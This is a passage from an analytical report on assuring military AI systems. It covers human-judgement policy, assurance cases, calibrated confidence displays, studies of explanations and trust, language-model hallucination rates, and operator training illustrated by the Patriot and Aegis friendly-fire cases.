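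The items on this list would make good subclaims, although the directive does not require an assurance case. It requires "sufficient confidence", scaled to the consequences of an unintended engagement, but sets no figure for how much evidence is enough. Outsiders can't tell what that standard has meant in practice, because the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about which weapons the review applies to, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

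Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines autonomous weapons as weapons that can engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander could exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to launch, hours before the weapon engages a target.

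Anyone relying on the 2023 rules should confirm that the department has not since replaced them. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that they were last updated in January 2023. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days, by 3 September, and an annual review after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the revision as still pending in July.

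Two disputes about the revision concern operators. In the first, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would protect its own troops and allies if the new text compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The second is about the directive's scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants it to cover mission planning and target selection. Similarly, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

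The drone shows why scope matters. The boxes its detector draws may end up in a targeting database, where another unit uses them to plan a strike. The detector then contributes to a use of force even though the drone is unarmed. The operator's card forbids choosing targets, but the planner who opens the database has probably never seen the card. Extending the directive to target selection would close some of that gap, but it would require reviewing far more software.

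Britain's main rule is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024). Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers the ministry's development and use of AI generally, so it would apply to the unarmed drone. Projects must comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. A second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not generally available to the public, so outsiders can't easily judge how much evidence a project must produce.

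The British standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care. Like the American directive, they leave others to define "appropriate". An assurance case can make the word testable through specific subclaims. For the surveillance console in the opening example, one might be that a typical operator can check a label against the second sensor within ten seconds, at dusk, while handling other reports.

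American civilian agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone who did not help develop it. The agency must also train the system's users, ensure that a human can intervene, monitor its performance, offer affected people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

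M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, but it may influence policy for them. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered a separate policy for those systems, also within 90 days, and asked for it to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. The appeal rule would be difficult to carry over, because a person whose lorry a drone has misidentified would have no opportunity to appeal. The duty to consult users, which has no equivalent in Directive 3000.09, would be easy to carry over.

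European Union law offers defence buyers less, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper in 2025 called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. It is guidance, so each government still decides who approves its forces' systems and on what evidence. Shared guidance could at least reduce the number of different assurance cases that a vendor selling to several European armies has to write.

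### Which documents reach the operator

By the time a system is approved, several people have documented its weaknesses, mostly for each other to read. Public rules rarely specify who receives which document, so the last column below gives the likely pattern.

| Document | Main readers | Most useful content for an operator | Likely to reach her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data card | Developers and assessors | Terrain, seasons and sensors missing from the training data | No |
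| Model card | Developers and assessors | Intended uses and measured accuracy | No |
| System card | Assessors and approvers | Risks of the whole system in its setting | Rarely |
| Test report | The programme office and approvers | Results for each condition | As a summary, if at all |
| Assurance case | Approvers | Open doubts and limits on use | Rarely |
| Manual and procedures | Operators and maintainers | How to operate the system and respond to faults | Yes |

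The British ministry has given industry guidance on the cards. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, model cards alone don't show enough about a system's risks or setting, so suppliers also need data cards and system cards. The ministry wants the system card to be a "single source of truth" about the risks of the whole system. That is sensible for approvers, because a model card for the vehicle detector could report 95 per cent accuracy but omit that the drone's video sometimes freezes, since the video link isn't part of the model.

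An operator would struggle to use even a good system card on a mission. She is more likely to get the manual, which explains how to switch the detector on but may not mention that it misses a third of netted vehicles. Directive 3000.09 does offer real protection by requiring training and procedures that explain a system's limitations. It also calls for technologies and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", but it doesn't specify whether they include operators, and no provision gives her the test results.

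Yet the official who spoke to NOTUS said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. People rather than software should be accountable, but it is much more reasonable to hold an operator responsible for ignoring a warning on her card than for a weakness that her superiors knew about and never told her. A signed record of which version of the card she received would help an investigator tell these cases apart.

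Some weaknesses never reach her superiors because the vendor doesn't disclose them. The June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This supports the card's software version line, since an unannounced update would make the rest of the card unreliable. But the memorandum does not require vendors to disclose their training data or known failures.

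A buyer can often get the useful part of that information without the data itself. A vendor can answer "Were there any images of snow, and from which sensors?" in a sentence and reveal few trade secrets. The buyer should ask such questions before awarding the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to be forthcoming, and the contract should require updated answers with each new version.

If the vendor refuses to share the training record, the assurance case should show the refusal as an open doubt. Testers can then study the system from outside. M-25-21 directs civilian agencies without access to a model's code or data to query the system and observe its outputs, or to send the vendor test data and obtain the results. Outside testing can show that a detector fails in snow, but it is much less likely to reveal that snow needs testing, so the training record is still worth requesting.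 Until the vendor provides it, the authority can approve the system only for the conditions that testers have covered.

### Two objections to assurance cases

An assurance case is an argument for approval, and its writers usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. The British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found a similar problem. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, and had treated the case as paperwork.

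The guidebook's solution is to have the team write down defeaters, the things that could make its claim false, so that it is less likely to overlook them. This helps only if the team includes the doubts it can't answer. The drone's vendor could list defeaters about netting, fog and shadows, answer every one, and leave out that no ordinary crew had flown the system.

To remedy this, someone with no stake in the schedule, such as an independent tester or an experienced operator from another unit, should list the doubts before seeing the team's answers. The team should also state in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. For the drone, that might be fewer than 75 correct boxes in the first 100 on patrol. With these safeguards, the method seems better than the usual alternative of separate test reports. Those can be just as selective, and nobody has to state the argument that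 connects them to the mission, so a reviewer has less to challenge.

The other objection is that nobody will read the case. The guidebook concedes that cases for complex systems take considerable time and resources and can become intricate and hard to manage. A commander who has one morning to decide will read only the summary, which is where inconvenient doubts are most likely to be left out.

Defenders reply that few people need to read the whole case. An independent reviewer should read all of it, the commander needs the top claim and its main subclaims, and the operator needs the card. Software can keep these versions consistent. The guidebook points to AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center for recording and managing assurance cases. The reply is persuasive if the commander's first page states every unresolved doubt in plain words, such as "No reconnaissance crew has used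 this system," because a short sentence like that could change the decision.

Frequent software updates make the problem of length worse. Burges Salmon's summary of the British guidance describes assurance as a cycle in which risks and benefits are continuously reviewed. Under the DoD's 30-day target for new commercial models, a team could be revising its case every few weeks. A well-organised case makes revision easier because the team can see which evidence an update affects. If version 2.4 of the detector changes only the learned model, the test of the warning for a lost radio link may still be valid. The team would have to repeat the trials on finding vehicles and on false boxes, and may have to repeat the crew trial, because crews may react differently to a different pattern of errors.

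The operator can read her card before take-off, but when a box appears and she has ten seconds to deal with it, she will depend on what she remembers and what is on the screen.

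## Confidence displays and explanations during a mission

During a mission, the screen can give an operator a confidence score, a reason for the label, the data behind it, a warning that conditions are outside those tested, or a handover of control. Engineers have to build the basis for each of these into the system, so a programme office can't get them late in development by asking for a better screen.

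| On the screen | What engineers must build first | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score ("92%") | A conversion from the model's raw output to a probability, based on images kept out of training | Conditions differ from those in the test images |
| Reason ("raised tube at the rear") | A method for finding what actually changed the model's output | The reason is plausible but had no effect on the output |
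| Data used ("infrared camera, 14:02") | A record linking each label to its sensors and times | Two entries come from the same sensor |
| Warning of untested conditions | A list of tested conditions, and instruments that measure them in flight | Nobody thought to measure the thing that changed |
| Handover of control | Early detection of trouble, and controls that still work | The operator has too little time to take over |

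Some warnings are simple to produce. According to its card, the reconnaissance drone's detector was approved for summer daylight at 100 to 300 metres, and the drone can check the date, time and height with its clock and altimeter. Warning about dust is harder, because software has to judge whether each image differs too much from those in the tests, and it will make mistakes. Suppose one scene in 50 is unlike those in the tests, and the software flags 90 per cent of these scenes and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 scenes, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49. Nearly three in four warnings are then false, and a crew may learn to ignore them.

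A handover also takes time, and sometimes a working radio link. A case study for *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper by the TAID Working Group, describes a hypothetical operator of an armed drone that can finish an attack autonomously if jamming cuts the link. She has to be certain that the autonomous mode is off while she flies it over her own troops, because the drone can't tell friend from foe. When she later chooses an enemy armoured vehicle as the target, she has to confirm the engagement in the interface. But the vehicles are throwing up dust, and she has little information about how well the drone can track through it. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and after that she can't abort.

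In that case, she needs the information before she confirms. The working group suggests showing her an estimate of how well the drone can track and hit the target in the present conditions, in a form that doesn't overload or distract her.

### What a calibrated score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 identifications marked 90 per cent confident, about 90 should be correct. More generally, for every score s,

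P(label is correct | score = s) = s.

The count will vary by chance. If the labels are independent, a perfectly calibrated system will usually get between 84 and 96 of those 100 right. A count of 87 is therefore within the normal range, but a count of 70 is a sign of a fault.

A model's raw scores often aren't calibrated. A typical image classifier divides 100 per cent among the classes it learned, and training can push it to assign nearly all of that to one class. Engineers correct for this by comparing raw scores with the model's accuracy on images kept out of training. If labels with a raw score of 99 per cent were right 92 per cent of the time, the screen should show 92 per cent.

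A calibrated confidence score can still be useless. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time could show "90%" beside every label and be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.95, the operator would never accept a label and would always act alone, scoring 0.5 on average. If another detector with the same overall accuracy showed calibrated scores of 99 per cent for half its labels and 81 per cent for the rest, she could accept the 99s and act alone on the 81s, which would raise her average to 0.70.

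### When the conditions change

A score calibrated on the console's earlier test set, in which half the vehicles were launchers, is too high on patrol, where launchers are rare. The correction is

odds on patrol = odds shown × (odds of a launcher on patrol ÷ odds of a launcher in the test set).

A score of 92 per cent means odds of 0.92/0.08, or 11.5 to 1. If one vehicle in a hundred on patrol is a launcher, the corrected odds are 11.5 × 1/99, or 0.116, which is a probability of about 10 per cent. Software can make this correction automatically, given a reasonable estimate of how common launchers are.

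The formula works only if launchers and other vehicles look the way they did in testing, so the correction can fail on new terrain or with a new sensor. The Air Force's experimental targeting program, which was overconfident with data from a different sensor, is an extreme example. Part of the problem is that a classifier trained only on launchers, lorries and tanks will divide 100 per cent of its confidence among those three, even if the object is a grain silo.

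An enemy can also deliberately make the score wrong. Suppose the console labels 100 objects as launchers at 90 per cent confidence, and 90 of them are launchers. The enemy then sets out 60 inflatable decoys that receive the same label and score. The console still shows 90 per cent, but only 90 of the 160 labels, or 56 per cent, are correct. Someone who knows what the detector responds to can design decoys that trigger it. The console should therefore show a high score only in conditions where testers have checked it, and elsewhere show the word "untested", which would be more useful than a number.

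### Pilots with unreliable scores

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied what happens when the displayed scores are wrong. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half of them military pilots and half with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit.

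Every mission had five tracks that could be real targets or decoys. The tablet combined readings from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score for each track, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the readings from individual aircraft to check the combined score. After each decision, they learned from a message whether they had been right. In two missions, they also had to avoid hostile fishing boats.

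The scores were accurate throughout one mission and inaccurate throughout another. In a third mission they were accurate for three tracks and then inaccurate for two, and in the fourth they were inaccurate for three and then accurate for two. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Average trust, weighted toward ratings given soon after the messages, was 3.82 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the other two. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the missions that began with accurate scores.

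Trust followed accuracy, which is encouraging, but the participants learned the correct answer after every decision, and a crew in combat often won't. Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because a change in accuracy during a mission made no significant difference. If so, an operator might keep trusting a console that works well for the first hour even after dust makes it less accurate.

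The evidence for this anchoring is weaker. The mission that began well and then deteriorated had three accurate scores and the mission that improved had two, so the missions differed in the number of accurate scores as well as their order. A sample of 28 is also small for showing that a change had no effect. In addition, the paper's text and table give different sequences for two of the missions.

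The study doesn't show whether transparency helps, because everyone had the same display and only the accuracy of its scores varied. CAE USA, the simulation and training company that employs Scielzo and Lin, funded the study. The 80 per cent cut-off is also questionable as a rule for attacking. In the earlier example of a scarce weapon, the threshold was 95 per cent, so a pilot who followed the cut-off and attacked at a score of 85 would be attacking too readily, even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

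### Explanations that make people agree

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether transparency helps by varying what they showed to 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The model based its advice on photographs and specifications together, and the researchers selected the cars so that it was right 75 per cent of the time.

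One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. A third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and a fourth saw the separate verdicts and explanations for everything.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
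| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People made more correct decisions when they had more information, but mainly because they followed the advice more often. They didn't get better at spotting its errors. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups were. The benefit of explanations passed the researchers' planned statistical test, but the overall benefit of separate verdicts did not.

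When the separate verdicts agreed, participants who could see them rejected 25 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who couldn't. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. All the verdicts also came from the same model, so the same mistake could affect more than one of them. An operator could be misled in this way if her console listed a camera and a radar as agreeing when the same software had interpreted both.

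The extra accuracy could do a military buyer more harm than good. Compared with the overall advice alone, the fullest display added about 7.2 correct acceptances and 2 wrong ones per 100 decisions. In the scarce-weapon example, accepting a correct label is worth 0.5 more than acting alone and accepting a wrong one is worth 9.5 less, so the additional acceptances would gain 3.6 and lose 19.

These participants judged car prices online, with no lives at stake and no feedback to learn from, so the percentages don't transfer to a crew. However, Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis with the same general pattern, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations didn't improve it further on average.

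### Explanations for a particular decision

Razin and Alexander call it a myth that making AI more transparent and explainable automatically produces trust. Explanations take effort to read, so they can overload an operator and lead her to accept output without questioning it. They can also confuse her and lower her trust in a system that deserves it. An explanation that oversimplifies how the model reached its output may either raise or lower her trust.

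Many users don't examine explanations closely. Razin and Alexander argue that designers expect people to assess each explanation logically, but people often just form a general impression of whether to trust the system. Simply seeing an explanation can then reassure them, even if they learn nothing from it. Lower trust isn't always a failure, though, because openness about a poor system should reduce trust in it.

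Razin and Alexander draw on other people's experiments in many settings, so they can show that these effects can happen but not how often they happen to military operators. Their argument is compatible with explanations designed around a particular decision. They report strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will behave have better-calibrated trust in its capability.

To help an operator catch errors, an explanation has to look different when the label is wrong, in a way she can check. Suppose the console marks a launcher at 92 per cent and an arrow points to "raised tube at the rear". She looks for the tube. Assume she would see one behind 95 per cent of correct labels and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If she sees it, the probability that the label is correct becomes

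(0.92 × 0.95) / (0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.20) = 0.98,

which is above her threshold of 0.95. If she doesn't see it, the probability falls to 0.42. A paragraph about how the model weighs shape and heat, which would read the same for right and wrong labels, would leave her at 0.92 with less time.

Some experiments support this approach. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically. They also cite experiments in which people were better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how likely the advice was to be correct, or how uncertain the system was about that case.

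For systems with several data sources, they suggest showing each source's result only when the results conflict, along with what the conflict means for reliability. The console might show "Camera: launcher. Radar: lorry. Labels like this are right 6 times in 10." Their experiment didn't test this design, and it would help only if disagreement between sources predicted errors, which testers would have to establish first. Still, it seems a better use of ten seconds than a general account of the model's reasoning, which the operator could read after the mission.

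### Language models that guess

Staff who ask a language model a question may have even less information for judging the answer than the operator at the console. The model can write just as fluently when its answer is wrong, and the answer usually comes without a confidence score. Users can ask the model for a confidence estimate, but someone has to test such estimates against results before anyone relies on them.

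A model that doesn't know an answer can either decline or guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November by a company that tests AI models, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the rate as

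hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined).

The rate therefore leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59 per cent means that, of every 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly, it answered 59 wrongly and declined to answer 41. It doesn't mean 59 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. A user cares more about what share of the answers she receives are wrong. She can work this out for three other models from the October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

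| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 21 |

The 65 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its overall score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The questions cover a broad range of topics, so none of these figures predicts how often a model will be wrong about a unit's own documents. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1 per cent.

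Buyers have to check what each vendor means by "hallucination rate". Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent a few hours later. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51 per cent that month, down from 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rate can change this much between models, staff can't assume a new model will guess as often as the old one did.

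Showing the source passage beside each statement lets a user check the statement against the evidence, which an explanation alone doesn't allow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. The relationships were small, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to consult the evidence. But one participant described trusting the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence.

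A model that declines more often is safer but leaves more work for the user. Suppose an analyst accepts every answer the model gives, and a correct answer is worth 1. If she can look up the questions it declines, making each worth 0.5, Gemini 4 Carbon serves her better than Claude Opus 5.5 even if wrong answers cause no loss. If she has no other source, so declined questions are worth nothing, Opus 5.5 is better only while the loss from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6. In intelligence work the loss will often be higher, because someone may act on the answer.

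## Training operators to know when the system fails

How an operator responds to an on-screen warning about a label depends on what she already expects from the system, and training shapes most of those expectations before her first mission. Training has to teach her the controls, such as how to accept a label or switch the detector off. It should also teach her the conditions in which labels go wrong and what a wrong label looks like. Instructors can test whether operators know the controls with a short list of tasks, so a hurried course can easily leave out the system's limits.

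An earlier example shows how much operators gain from knowing the system's limits. The system was right 99 per cent of the time in clear air, where nine missions in ten took place, and 79 per cent of the time in dust. With the values used for a scarce weapon, accepting the system's labels is worth an average of 0.90 in clear air and −1.10 in dust, while acting without them is worth 0.50.

| What she learned in training | What she does | Average value |
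|---|---|---|
| The controls only | Accepts every label | 0.70 |
| "The system makes mistakes" | Acts alone every time | 0.50 |
| "The system is unreliable in dust" | Accepts labels in clear air, acts alone in dust | 0.86 |

A vague warning can therefore do more harm than no warning, if it puts her off the system altogether.

### How expectations form

A briefing is the cheapest way to teach operators a system's limits. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that it should also cover operators' own limits, such as behavioural adaptation, the habit of taking more risks when equipment feels safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, drove faster and closer to the car in front. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom are serving military officers, think operators who know about this habit can correct for it, but their evidence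 comes mainly from road safety.

Operators who have been briefed on a system's limits can still come to rely on it too much as they use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote, explaining that he was absorbed in emails and calls. He knew this was not a recommended use. The study also cites research in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly weaker ones. This is a concern for units that may receive a new model every month.

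People also learn by watching others. If an instructor accepts every label without checking it, trainees will probably do the same, whatever is in the manual.

### Practising with failures

A trainee may never see the system fail during ordinary practice. If she works through 50 labels from a system that is right 97 per cent of the time, she has a 22 per cent chance (0.97 to the power of 50) of seeing no errors. With 100 labels from a system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance is 61 per cent.

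Instructors can deliberately include system failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated fault-diagnosis aid. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

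Too many inserted failures could teach a trainee to distrust a reliable system. If 20 labels in every 100 are wrong during training, she may conclude that the system is right 80 per cent of the time. If her threshold for accepting its advice is 0.95, she would then reject all of it, even if the system is 97 per cent accurate in the field. Instructors should therefore tell her that they added errors to help her recognise failures, give her the real figures for each condition so that she knows how often to expect failures, and finish the course with sessions at a realistic error rate.

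### Patriot's reputation before 2003

The US Army's experience with Patriot shows what can happen when training doesn't cover a system's limits. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the trouble to Patriot's design. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends targets and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

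The engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a mistaken launch would have been a tolerable risk in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that its software can misidentify. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

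That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army reported success against most of the missiles Patriot engaged, but the physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that video of the interceptions indicated high miss rates. Hawley doesn't take a side in that dispute, but he mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and writes that success made the Army complacent.

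Patriot's worst failure of that war also involved poor communication with its users. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage a Scud missile that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and made a tiny error on each count. After 100 hours of continuous running, its clock was off by 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong place. Rebooting would have reset the clock. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

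Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, found in 1992 that the Army had warned users a few days before the attack about "very long run times". The warning didn't say how many hours were too long. The crew needed a rule they could follow, such as "reboot every eight hours".

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against routine use of Patriot's automatic mode, and urged caution on the developers of the system and its training. They did not act on the warning, and the Army cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. Testing didn't expose the danger either. As Razin and Alexander note, many friendly flights in the 2003 war had features missing from the tests, and a few hundred simulated flights could not have ruled out an error that affects one flight in ten thousand.

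An error can be rare across all flights and still make an alert unreliable. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, two of them against friendly aircraft. If friendly forces flew, for illustration, 20,000 sorties, Patriot shot down one aircraft per 10,000 sorties. But 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes, and that figure is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire.

### The two aircraft Patriot shot down

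On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query for identification, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

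Several checks might have saved the aircraft, but each one had been weakened before the crew sat down.

| Possible check | Why it failed or didn't happen |
|---|---|
| Does the object identify itself as friendly? | The Tornado's transponder probably had a power fault, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode |
| Does it keep flying like a missile? | Training taught crews to engage early, although the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited |
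| Can another unit identify it? | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Does Iraq have a missile that behaves like this? | The software used broad criteria based on missiles from around the world, and the training covered generic threats |

The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. They had learned to trust the system and react quickly, which makes sense against a real missile because waiting could have cost them their lives. However, they had not practised judging when it was safe to wait.

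After the Tornado shootdown, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that a commander could take a second look before anything fired. The US Navy F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" intended only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would then fire by itself. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. A single drill could have taught the officer how the modes worked together.

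An Army board recommended a reprimand because it judged that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Razin and Alexander take a similar view of both shootdowns. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias, since crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Both views have merit. The information was at least partly available, but people rarely look for evidence against a system when their training rewards speed and their commanders treat it as reliable, so a reprimand would not have prepared the next crew any better.

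### What the Army changed afterwards

The Army then asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Major General Michael Vane described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and started teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Training also included incidents like those of 2003.

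Hawley found these changes incomplete. Courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made similar mistakes. He recommends training built around "tough cases" that force people to work out what is happening. The Army's own board had criticised the earlier emphasis on "rote drills". Drills can prepare crews for false tracks that look like those of 2003, but the next false track may come from a different fault.

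He is also unsure that any training would be enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over in seconds, so he considers it unreasonable to expect them to consistently supervise a complex automated system. Operators also lose skills they don't use. This lowers H, the value of acting alone in the earlier threshold, so relying on the machine becomes the better choice even though the machine has not improved. Regular practice without the system keeps H from falling.

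Hawley's evidence comes from one weapon, and he has some interest in this reading of events because he had predicted the trouble. But the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training. Hawley doesn't oppose automation, and he regards too little trust as a danger in a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every shot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

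### The Navy's approach to Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |
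| Training | Rote drills and fast reactions | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction, and calls for continual training |
| Major failure | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 | USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner in 1988 |

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. Training operators to question a system doesn't help if they then trust a worse judgement of their own.

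The comparison is useful but can't isolate the effect of training. The manual dates from three years after the airliner was shot down, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The designs also differ. Sailors can switch on separate Aegis rules for identifying tracks, clearing false ones and firing, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, so Aegis crews have more opportunities to use their judgement.

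The Navy manual doesn't always call for caution either. Its rule when time is short and a contact doesn't identify itself correctly is that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that rule might also have fired on the Tornado.

### A system that F-16 pilots came to trust

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, is a more encouraging case. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands back control. The pilot can override it. By early 2019 its developers credited it with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots.

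Researchers studied pilots' trust in the system as it entered service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons and colleagues, 2016) examined what test pilots wanted from it. The pilots trusted software that rarely intervened unnecessarily and that recovered the aircraft much as they would have. Training also helped because it let them see and verify that the system worked. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016) surveyed 142 operational pilots online about their attitudes to the system and the factors behind their trust.

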